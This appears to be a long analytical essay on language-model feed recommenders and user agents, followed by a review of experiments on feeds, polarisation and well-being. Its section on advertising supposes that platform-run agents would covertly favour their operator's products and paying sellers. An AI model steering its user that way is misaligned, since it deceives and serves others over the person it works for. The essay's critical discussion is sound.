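A chronological feed of followed accounts needs no behavioural data, but it grows unmanageable and, in their view, demands too much attentional agency, because each user has to do all the finding and sorting. This objection also applies in part to their own proposal, which requires users to write a statement of their wishes and keep it up to date. They admit that there is no easy solution, and hope for interfaces that balance effort against convenience. Still, the statement takes less work than the chronological feed. The policy researcher in the earlier example wrote four sentences once, while someone who follows 300 accounts has to sort through their posts every day.

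Using better signals in existing feeds is a more serious alternative to language-model recommenders. Facebook replaced the single "like" with several reactions. Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts, ranks notes partly by whether reviewers with diverse views approve of them. For Reels, Facebook's short videos, Meta trained a model on users' answers to surveys about their interests. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* reports that the model raised accuracy to 71.5%, from 59.5% with rules of thumb. Precision, the share of videos marked as interesting that really were, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of interesting videos that the system caught, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Meta modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. It tested the change on more than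 10 million users.

This partly fixes the problem of inferring what users want from what they do. But Meta keeps the same logs and the same control, and Lazar and colleagues object to all such reforms on those grounds. Their case against better signals therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight one gives to surveillance and power.

The remaining alternative, known as middleware, is to let outsiders do the ranking. Users would stay on the platform but choose among competing recommenders. Lazar and colleagues say the idea has largely stalled because platforms refuse to share behavioural records, citing competition and data-protection law. They mention the custom feeds on Bluesky, a social network with an open protocol, as an exception.

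The exception deserves more attention than they give it. AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, part of the documentation for Bluesky's protocol, explains how any developer can run a program that chooses posts by any method, and recommends drawing on a live stream of everything published on the network. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described one such feed, "For You", which an outsider known as spacecowboy runs from a gaming PC in a living room. It finds people who like the same posts as the user and shows what else they like. Running it for about 72,000 users costs $30 a month, about as much as the language-model digest described earlier costs for a single reader.

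For You is a purely behavioural recommender, yet no platform company runs it, and building it did not require a language model. It was possible because likes on Bluesky are public. Behavioural ranking seems to concentrate power only where one company can keep the records to itself. If so, opening the records would be an alternative remedy, but it would reduce privacy, since anyone can collect the same likes that spacecowboy can. Someone who cares mainly about power therefore has good reason to prefer open records to the proposal by Lazar and colleagues, while someone who cares mainly about surveillance does not.

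### An intimate profile

According to Lazar and colleagues, users or regulators could forbid the collection of behavioural records without worsening a language-model recommender's rankings. The accuracy tests do not support so strong a claim, since the best models in them had learned from behavioural records. Even if Lazar and colleagues are right that the recommender can do without data about millions of other people, it would still need to know a lot about its own user.

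The policy researcher's agent has information about who matters to her, what she works on and which of her views to challenge, and it can sign in to her accounts. It may therefore be able to infer why she lingered over a post, while a platform may have recorded only that she did.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that current recommenders, which work from statistical patterns, shift behaviour slightly across an enormous population but usually have little effect on any one person, as the very low click-through rates on targeted advertisements suggest. An agent would have the kind of knowledge about its user that a close friend has, and a company that controlled the agent could use that knowledge much more precisely.

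The proposal replaces a shallow record of everyone with a deep record of each person. Whether this means less surveillance depends on who can read the record. Lazar and colleagues argue that users must control their own profiles, and more tightly as the profiles become more accurate. If the model runs on the user's own laptop, nobody else needs to see the profile. In July 2025 they thought it plausible that the most capable models of that time would run on consumer devices within two years. But two months earlier, in their paper, Lazar, Kapoor and Kolt had written that running effective agents on people's own devices would probably be infeasible "for some time", so it was important to have affordable computing power elsewhere, such as in an encrypted private cloud. If an agent instead calls a company's model over the internet, every request sends that company the relevant parts of the profile.

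Other advocates of personal agents would have them collect more data. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) proposes an agent that combines signals from across a person's device to infer their overall situation. Such an agent could hold more information about someone than any platform does. The safeguard is user ownership, but it fails if the device is hacked or the user later accepts less favourable terms.

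### Access to the platforms

Lazar and colleagues say their recommenders would not need the cooperation of existing platforms. An agent could use a browser as a person would, and so collect posts even where a platform restricts its API, the official channel through which programs request data. They call this bottom-up interoperability. Someone who can follow friends on four networks from a single digest no longer has to stay on any of them, so the platforms lose their power to keep users.

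For the same reason, the platforms will try to prevent it. An agent that reads a page for its user doesn't look at advertisements. If the agent signs in with the user's account, the platform can suspend that account. Kapoor and colleagues expect platforms to restrict such agents in every way they can. The researchers want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents that use the ordinary interface, and perhaps to require platforms to offer authorised agents an API.

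Most of the papers, blogs and forums that the researcher's digest draws on are open to any program. But over a third of its items were friends' posts, and some of those came from LinkedIn and Threads, whose owners could block the agent. An independent recommender can therefore do without the platforms' cooperation for most of what she reads, but not for the friends' posts that keep people on platforms. Lazar and colleagues reply that regulators have the motive and the authority to ensure competition. They may be right, but the recommender would then depend on the government's cooperation instead of the platforms'.

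A ban on blocking would also remove a defence against agents run by the big platforms. Kapoor and colleagues note that websites might obstruct these agents, for instance through files like robots.txt, which specify what automated visitors may fetch, and they count this among the reasons such agents might prove less harmful than feared. A general right of access would let in Meta's agent along with independent ones, so regulators would have to tell them apart. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials for agents that could, among other things, certify a duty of loyalty to the user.

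### Power over the models

Even an agent with full access needs a model, and power may pass to whoever supplies it. Lazar and colleagues have a good reply to part of this worry. They argue that the quality of the ranking depends mainly on how the model was trained, and very little on how many people use the service. A new service with ten users could therefore rank as well as one with ten million. This would break the cycle in which a large service collects more data, uses it to improve its rankings, and so attracts more users.

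Other sources of power would remain. One is that few organisations can train the best models. Lazar and colleagues point to capable models that anyone can download, but Kapoor and colleagues think this supply is unstable because Meta and Google would probably use their licences to forbid agents that draw revenue away from their platforms, and Chinese developers have to follow the Communist Party's rules. An agent also becomes harder to leave the longer someone uses it, because switching means losing what it has learned about them and getting worse service until the new agent catches up. A plain-text statement of the user's wishes makes switching easier, since the user can paste it into a rival's agent, but what the old agent inferred from thousands of conversations is much harder to move.

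Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that agents that mediate everything people do online could shift power away from the platforms, or could give technology companies finer control over people's lives than they have now.

### The remaining obstacles

The paper concludes that none of the four technical problems it identifies is prohibitive: finding candidates without centralised data, running the models efficiently, representing preferences well, and defending against prompt injection. The evidence on retrieval and cost partly supports this, at least for a daily digest. The argument is weaker on prompt injection, which the paper describes as a serious threat but "not clearly worse" than the present situation. Even if that is true, users could still face a new danger in place of an old one.

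Lazar and colleagues treat several other objections as questions of design. For example, they answer the worry that social media would become a ghost town of agents reading on behalf of absent people by saying that designers can choose when to delegate and when to bring people together. A good design may exist, but this answer doesn't give anyone a reason to build it. They recognise the limits of such answers and say that only prototypes and evaluations of full systems can settle the matter.

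They also reply to critics who object to any use of language models, on grounds such as copyright, environmental damage and the power of large technology companies. They say these objections concern how companies train models, and that better training practices can meet them. But using models is not fully separate from training them, because a reader who pays for a daily digest helps to finance the next round of training.

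### Agents loyal to their users

Kapoor and colleagues assume that good agents will not emerge by default. They classify intermediaries by whether they represent one party or mediate between several, whose interests they advance, and how much they control what the parties can do. A lawyer, for example, should represent the client, while a platform mediates between users, sellers and advertisers, advances its own interests, and sets the terms on which these groups can meet. A "platform agent" would act as a platform does, but with more knowledge and more power to act. An "agent advocate" would represent only its user and have no obligations to a platform.

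Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to come first. Platform companies already have the users, along with records of how people carry out tasks, which are useful for training agents. They have also invested billions in AI and want a return. They can buy or undercut small rivals, while larger challengers such as OpenAI hope to become platforms themselves. To change this, Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and to models that platforms do not own, open standards that let agents work together, and rules against shutting out competitors. They also propose clearinghouses that would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion, much as payment networks check payments.

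Kapoor and colleagues consider three substantial objections. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, because making a model reliably follow its user's intentions is part of the unsolved problem of AI alignment. A company that builds a loyal agent may later change direction. And earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed. They answer that agents are more likely to succeed than past technologies, because agents can work across closed platforms and a company can build them on its own.

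"Unilaterally" conflicts with the rest of the paper. If platforms will block such agents unless regulators intervene, a small company cannot succeed alone. Kapoor and colleagues also call agent advocates a Pareto improvement on the default path, meaning that some would gain and nobody would lose. But the platforms would lose revenue by design, and the paper says a decentralised economy of agents would be riskier. The more modest claim, that users would be better off with loyal agents than disloyal ones, is much easier to accept.

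### What companies built in 2026

By the end of 2026, users of several large services could type what they wanted to see.

| Product | What the user can do | Who ranks the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | See, add and remove the topics the system associates with them | Instagram |
| Facebook, "Your Algorithm" | The same, and write requests to a chatbot | Facebook |
| YouTube, custom feed | Write one prompt for a separate feed | YouTube |
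| Bluesky, Attie | Describe a feed, which an AI agent then builds | The feed the user described |

Instagram's version uses a language model to put its ranking system's embeddings into words. People can't read the embeddings themselves, but according to the essay on Mosseri's account, a language model can now look at a cluster of similar posts and name it, for instance "men's fashion". Users see the names and can edit the list. Particle.news' *Meta Introduces Instagram 'Your Algorithm' in U.S. as Facebook Adopts Instagram-Style Redesign* reported the first launch, for short videos in the United States, and a "Dear Algo" command that Meta was developing for Threads.

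The controls reached Instagram's main feed in June 2026. Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users could not ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. The essay describes the loss of this kind of control as regrettable, but it also promises that users will be able to make requests about people.

Facebook's additions followed in October. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when a user marks a post "not interested", Facebook may ask what they disliked, and that the user can answer in their own words and see the recommendations change at once.

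YouTube keeps the prompted feed separate from the standard one. Its help page gives the example of someone who wants to unwind after work with guided meditations under ten minutes. The feature is experimental and works only in English in the United States. Users can have one prompted feed at a time, and it expires after 30 days without use. Videos watched in the prompted feed appear in the user's ordinary watch history and may influence the main recommendations.

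These controls address two of the four faults by letting people state their preferences, which restores some attentional agency. They do not reduce surveillance or the concentration of power, and YouTube's version uses people's stated wishes as another source of behavioural data. Companies can also still give more weight to a prediction that a user will reply to a post than to what the user asked for. Vendrov and Nixon were roughly right that companies would act once the technology was practical, but Lazar and colleagues more accurately predicted that incumbents would adopt partial solutions and keep their data and position.

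Bluesky's Attie comes closer to what they had in mind. Jay Graber, who gave up running Bluesky to build it, announced it on her blog, The Liquid Frontier, arguing that AI should serve people, not platforms. Users describe the posts they want, and a coding agent builds the feed. This suggests the language model mostly writes the sorting rules rather than reading every post for every reader. If so, the expensive step happens only once, and the finished feed could cost little more to run than For You.

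The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* reports that Attie's feeds work in any app on the protocol, so users can keep their feeds if they leave Bluesky. It also reports that Attie runs on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The app therefore depends on a large model provider, although it is independent of the large social platforms.

Bluesky is also small. It had 47 million registered users in October 2026, according to 24matins' *Attie* (2026), but Willison put the number active each day at around one million. Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026) connects a new research mode in Attie with slowing growth and a search for revenue. By October people could also use Attie to make games and quizzes, which 24matins links to Bluesky's wish for more engagement. Even outside the dominant platforms,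 a company has to attract users and earn money, so the worry that builders of loyal agents may change course applies to Bluesky as well, though this doesn't mean that it will rank posts by predicted replies.

OpenAI and Meta launched personal agents in 2026. These are closer in form to an agent recommender than any of the feed controls are. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, however, Meta is an established platform and OpenAI an aspiring one, so their agents count as platform agents unless the companies make a binding commitment to users' interests that outsiders can check.

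### Advertising

Most people pay nothing for their feeds, but an agent that prepares a digest every morning costs money to run. Advertising could cover that cost, but the agent's operator would then have to please advertisers as well as the user.

Meta already uses people's conversations with its assistant to sell advertising. Meta (2025) announced in October that from 16 December it would use interactions with its AI features to personalise the posts, videos and advertisements people see. More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month. Someone who tells the assistant they plan to take up running might then see advertisements for shoes on Instagram, though users can still adjust what they see through their advertising preferences. Lazar and colleagues want people to explain their goals to a machine so that it can serve those goals, but Meta's example shows that a company can also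 use those explanations to sell advertising.

An operator could also influence the recommendations. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to favour the operator's own products and those of sellers who buy advertisements or share revenue. Today a customer who suspects bias can look elsewhere, but people who let an agent search for them would have less chance to notice it.

*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* concludes that no system can be a user's trusted agent and also optimise for platform profit. This is too strong as a general rule, since a company funded by subscriptions may profit because its customers trust it. The conflict arises when a company is paid by someone other than its users, or is paid for the time they spend. YouTube counts viewing in custom feeds towards creators' earnings as usual, and says it is monitoring the feature's effect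 on views, watch time and revenue.

### The law

The law so far gives independent agents little help if platforms shut them out. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, requires interoperability only for messaging apps. In July 2025, Lazar and colleagues noted an agreement to discuss, in future revisions, whether it would be feasible to extend this requirement to social media. In the United States, the ACCESS Act would require platforms to work with one another, but it was only a proposal.

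Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. People in the EU can therefore decline behavioural ranking on services such as Instagram and YouTube, but the article does not entitle them to substitute their own recommender.

Kapoor and colleagues see some further protection in the EU's AI Act, whose Article 5 prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI, and in state privacy laws such as California's. In 2025 they thought it highly unlikely that the United States would pass a comparable federal law. They recommend that governments apply existing data portability rules to agents from the start, so that users can switch providers whenever they wish. Portability would help the policy researcher move her own profile to a new agent, but it would not give that agent a right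 to read her friends' posts on LinkedIn.

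## Evidence on feeds, political attitudes and hostility

Lazar and colleagues' argument would be much stronger if engagement-driven feeds shifted people's political opinions or set them against each other, but it does not depend on either effect.

Critics of feeds often treat three separate claims as one: that feeds change what people see, change what they think about politics, and polarise them. One can be true without the others. A ranking system could double the number of angry political posts someone sees and leave their opinions unchanged. It could also push everyone's opinions in the same direction without making anyone more hostile.

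Most experiments measure hostility as affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. Participants rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and researchers take the difference. In the United States this gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year over the last four decades (Stray, Baker and colleagues, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

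### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known experiment took place during the 2020 US election, in partnership with Meta. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to a reverse-chronological feed for three months. They recruited around 40,000 volunteers, according to the press report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

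*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Facebook's chronological feed showed people very different content from the ranked one. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the ranked feed to 48.1% of the chronological one, and posts from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7% (p < 0.005 for both). People saw more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half.

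Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, disagreement over policy or political knowledge, and Iyer reports no difference in turnout. The researchers concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects", as quoted in Reason's *Our news feeds ourselves* (2023).

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports another experiment in the same project, designed to test the effect of echo chambers. It cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. Participants saw more content from the other political side and less uncivil language. None of eight attitude measures changed, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

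### Disputes over the Meta results

Meta changed the ranked feed while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the election, some of them to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

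The emergency measures could account for much of the difference that Guess and colleagues reported, which was 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the measures caused the whole 24% fall and had applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would have had only about 22% less without them. But the fall dates from 3 November, nearly six weeks into the experiment, so the right correction is probably smaller. Bagchi and colleagues add that the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently and that a surge in election rumours could make their own estimate too low.

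The criticism mainly concerns what the feed showed. It affects the null result on attitudes less directly, because the control group may have had an unusually tame feed, leaving less for the chronological feed to improve on.

Participants given chronological feeds were also still exposed to algorithmic ranking. Iyer reports that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, where other recommenders chose what they watched. Their friends' feeds were still ranked, so ranking continued to influence what those friends shared. An experiment that changes one person's feed at a time cannot measure effects on what everyone else writes, a limitation that *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* also raises.

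In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, reads three of the Meta experiments as showing effects on affective polarisation below 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another). Nationwide, affective polarisation has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. He guesses that the total effect of social media, over many years and on whole circles of friends, could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments detect. He infers that the results are consistent with social media having caused all of the growth, but his own multiplier would account for at most 0.6 standard deviations (20 × 0.03), a little over half.

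Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation. It had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries don't show a similar rise. These are better reasons for doubt than the experiments provide.

Some critics also distrust the partnership. Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed as its observer, concluded that Meta had influenced the research agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence. But he called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, according to Iyer.

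### Switching the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without X's help. In 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For You" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other. Some participants had already chosen the chronological feed, which allowed the researchers to test what happens when someone starts using the algorithm as well as when someone stops. The Meta design tested only stopping, which was a larger problem than the company's involvement.

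They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer. The final sample was 4,965 people, of whom 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who had to switch feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

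| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (95% confidence interval) | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 (p = 0.40) |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 (p = 0.45) |
| Holds a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 (p = 0.61) |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 (p = 0.86) |

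The Republican priorities include inflation, immigration and crime. Each person could score 0, a third, two-thirds or 1 on that measure, so 4.7 points is the shift in the average score, not the percentage of users who changed sides. The interval runs from almost zero to nearly twice the 4.7-point estimate.

Because a few of so many outcomes would look significant by chance, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

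Switching X's algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation (estimated at −0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off). The algorithm changed some of people's political views without making them detectably more hostile to the other party.

### Why switching off did nothing

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen on each tab. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts from political activists were 27% more likely to appear, while posts from news organisations were 58% less likely.

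The ranked feed shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, and some people then follow those accounts. Among participants who had been on the chronological feed, those switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists (by 0.18 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.32), but showed no such change for liberal accounts or news outlets.

These choices would still affect people's feeds if they turned the algorithm off. After the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched (interval 2.6 to 15.5), an increase of 60%. This estimate rests on the small group who ran the extension a second time.

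Someone who has used the ranked feed for years therefore carries its influence into the chronological feed through the accounts they follow. A switch-off experiment compares two groups whose choice of accounts to follow was already influenced by the ranking, so it can measure the effect of continued ranking but not the effect ranking has already had. Participants in the Facebook experiment had also been using the ranked feed, so a null result there does not show that the ranking had never influenced them.

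Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit this explanation, because participants also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In a 2020 study, leaving for six weeks reduced participants' reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

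The explanation is weaker because people had chosen their original tab themselves, and those on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the sample to balance these characteristics did not remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off, but the researchers admit that an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, might explain both the choice of tab and the response to the algorithm. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the switch-off group was three times as large as the switch-on group, and a change of 0.12 standard deviations in the other direction should have been easy to detect.

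How far this explanation applies to Facebook is also uncertain. Many people's Facebook connections are friends and relatives they would have added anyway, so the ranking may have had less influence on who they connected with. Nobody has run the matching switch-on experiment there.

### How far the X result generalises

The study relied on most participants to report whether they had used the assigned tab. About 85% said they had used it always or most of the time, and the extension recorded a similar rate, 89%, among those who ran it. People who had to switch tabs were slightly more likely to drop out, but the researchers' checks suggest that this did not cause the result.

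The experiment tested the ranking algorithm X used in summer 2023, which the company has since replaced. The shift towards conservative positions may also be particular to that time and place. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues that the algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which happened to be conservative, and that the same method could favour the left elsewhere. But the experiment can't separate the effect of engagement from that of any deliberate preference by X's owner, and Gauthier and colleagues say their result may depend on the owner's preferences, among other things.

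Audits of other platforms found different political leanings. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used automated accounts with six political personas, from far left to far right, and found that YouTube's recommendations leaned left. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found a Republican skew on TikTok. To test whether popularity alone could explain the skew, the researchers also modelled what TikTok would have recommended based only on likes, shares, comments and similar counts. Because audits like these use automated accounts, they can measure what a platform recommends but not whether it changes people's opinions.

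### Can a feed change hostility at all?

X's algorithm may still have widened disagreement over policy without increasing hostility between the two sides. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

Feeds can affect hostility when they are designed to. For six months around the 2024 election, Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either to a control group with unchanged feeds or to one of five new rankings meant to reduce hostility or improve the supply of news. Together, the new rankings narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 points compared with the control group, which would undo two and a half years of the long-run trend. They reduced the researchers' full index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Cunningham's ceiling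 for the Meta experiments was 0.03, so those experiments could have missed an effect of this size.

Experiments that change individual users' feeds don't measure what would happen if everyone switched. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate this. In its simulations, moving all users to a chronological feed consistently makes the debate less segregated into camps and reduces activity by an average of 1.5 retweets per user. The researchers contrast this with the null result on individual attitudes from X. The two findings are compatible, because a network can become less divided without any of its members feeling warmer towards their opponents. However, the simulated effect depends on the model's accuracy, and no platform has switched all its users while outsiders measured the result.

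### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky's open design let William Brady and colleagues at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago build their own feeds, so they did not have to guess what a company's algorithm was doing. They randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific accounts.

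The engagement-based feed showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives an increase of 57.3% after the election for political posts alone. The researchers controlled the ranking and assigned people to groups at random, which no audit of a commercial feed can match. The results are therefore strong evidence that ranking by engagement, and not just people's choice of accounts to follow, amplifies such material.

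The engagement-based feed also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party and judge less accurately how acceptable other users found toxic posts. They did not post, like or share differently from the other groups. This result is consistent with the null findings on affective polarisation, because people can overestimate others' hostility without becoming more hostile themselves. But feeds could still harm political life in a way the thermometer does not measure, since people may see little point in talking to opponents who they believe despise them.

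Participants with the diversified feed saw less toxic content than those with the engagement-based one and, after the election, said they enjoyed Bluesky more. It is less clear why toxicity fell, because descriptions of the algorithm differ. Kellogg Insight says it only reduced the prominence of the loudest accounts, without judging content. Northwestern University says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If the university's description is right, the drop in toxicity was partly a direct result of filtering for it, and the experiment is weaker evidence that limiting the loudest accounts would reduce toxicity by itself.

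The researchers acknowledge that Bluesky's users lean left and that two months is a short time. They also built the engagement-based feed themselves to imitate commercial systems. The study shows what ranking by engagement can do, but the exact percentages don't transfer to Facebook or X.

### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Critics say YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers step by step into extremism. Researchers distinguish this "rabbit hole" from a "filter bubble", in which the system keeps offering more of what someone already agrees with. In a rabbit hole, the videos also become more extreme as the viewer goes on.

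Most early audits found the recommender at fault. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of this research, describes one study in which an automated program started from clips about martial arts and tiny houses and reached conspiracy videos by following recommendations. But most of these audits ignored personalisation, so they showed that such chains of recommendations existed, but not that YouTube would present them to any particular viewer.

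A later audit, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), simulated viewers with 100,000 sock puppets, which are automated accounts posing as people. YouTube recommended videos to partisan accounts that matched their politics, and for right-leaning accounts such videos became more common as the accounts followed more recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology, but a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts.

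The answer therefore depends partly on whether researchers measure ideology or the quality of sources. A channel that claims a government is hiding alien spacecraft may be no further left or right than a mainstream one. Haroon and colleagues found almost no rabbit hole in ideology, but they found something like one in source quality.

The videos recommended to a simulated viewer also differ from those people watch. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies of real viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people often reached political videos through links on other sites. They also ran sock-puppet accounts that began with real users' histories, and found that YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an extremist history once the account switched to moderate videos.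 Chen and colleagues found that viewing of extreme channels was rare and concentrated among people who already subscribed to them.

Subscriptions raise the same problem as the follow lists on X. If a recommendation first introduced someone to an extreme channel two years ago, an audit today will count that person's visits to it as their own choice. Liu, Hu and colleagues accept that the study by Chen and colleagues cannot rule this out.

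Four experiments with 8,883 participants tested whether recommendations change political attitudes, using a site that resembled YouTube and showed real recommendations from it. In three of the experiments, participants started with a video on gun control or the minimum wage and chose what to watch next from four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" effect by assigning people either a sequence of steadily more extreme videos or one that stayed equally extreme throughout.

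The slanted recommendations changed what people chose and how long they watched, but did not detectably polarise their attitudes. This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube radicalises large numbers of people in one sitting. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, though, and the researchers say they cannot rule out effects over years or on a small, vulnerable minority. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, so audits since then can't establish what the earlier version did.

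### Mechanisms that a language-model recommender would share

Much of what the Bluesky experiment found depends on optimising for engagement. A recommender that ranks items by their fit with "new papers on auditing AI systems" would not put a furious thread above a dull paper just because the thread attracts more replies. Optimising for engagement probably also explains the shift from newspapers to activists on X, where the ranked feed favoured posts with nearly five times as many likes. An assisted recommender would avoid these effects only to the extent that its platform lets the user's stated wishes outweigh predicted replies.

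The persistence that Gauthier and colleagues found does not depend on engagement, because any recommender that introduces people to new sources can have effects that continue after they stop using it. If an agent shows the policy researcher a newsletter and she adds it to her written statement, she will still be reading it after she cancels the agent. An evaluation that takes agents away from long-term users would therefore have the same weakness as the switch-off studies. Researchers would do better to give agents to people who have never had one and record which sources they keep.

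An agent that starts from the accounts its user already follows inherits those the old feeds led that person to follow. The null results from switching feeds off suggest that moving existing users to a new recommender would change their political views little, at least at first, unless the recommender also prompts them to reconsider their sources.

A digest can also misrepresent other people. Users of Bluesky's engagement-based feed misjudged their network because the posts they saw were not typical of it, and a language model choosing 15 items from 1,100 doesn't produce a typical sample either. The error might be in the opposite direction, since someone who asks for the best arguments against their own views may come to think their opponents are calmer and better informed than most of them are.

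People who write down what they want may also ask for views they already hold. Based on the experiments on Facebook and YouTube, seeing more like-minded content would have little effect on their attitudes over a few weeks or months. But the recommenders in those experiments only selected content that other people had made, whereas a language model can also summarise it, explain it and argue for it in its own words.

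## Evidence on feeds, well-being and compulsive use

A feed could make someone unhappy, or take up more of their evening than they wanted, without changing their politics. Arguments about these harms often conflate three questions: whether using social media lowers well-being, whether the ranking lowers it, and whether people use feeds more than they want to. The answers can differ. Someone might scroll for an hour longer than she intended and be no sadder. And if looking at friends' holiday photos makes someone miserable, the ranking may not be the cause, because a chronological feed would show him the same photos.

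### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiment on well-being was part of the same partnership with Meta as the study of chronological feeds. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. In autumn 2020 they offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the three answers into an index.

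Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations (p < 0.001), and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result is less certain, because its p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.14 after adjusting for the other outcomes tested. Both effects are small. The Facebook effect would move the median user to the 52nd percentile, and is about a fifth of the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

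Among participants who let the researchers track their app use, those who gave up Instagram spent all of the freed time in other apps, while those who gave up Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way and gained roughly nine minutes a day offline. Some of the time went to other ranked feeds, so the experiment compares using Instagram with using whatever people open instead, and provides little evidence about the effects of giving up feeds altogether.

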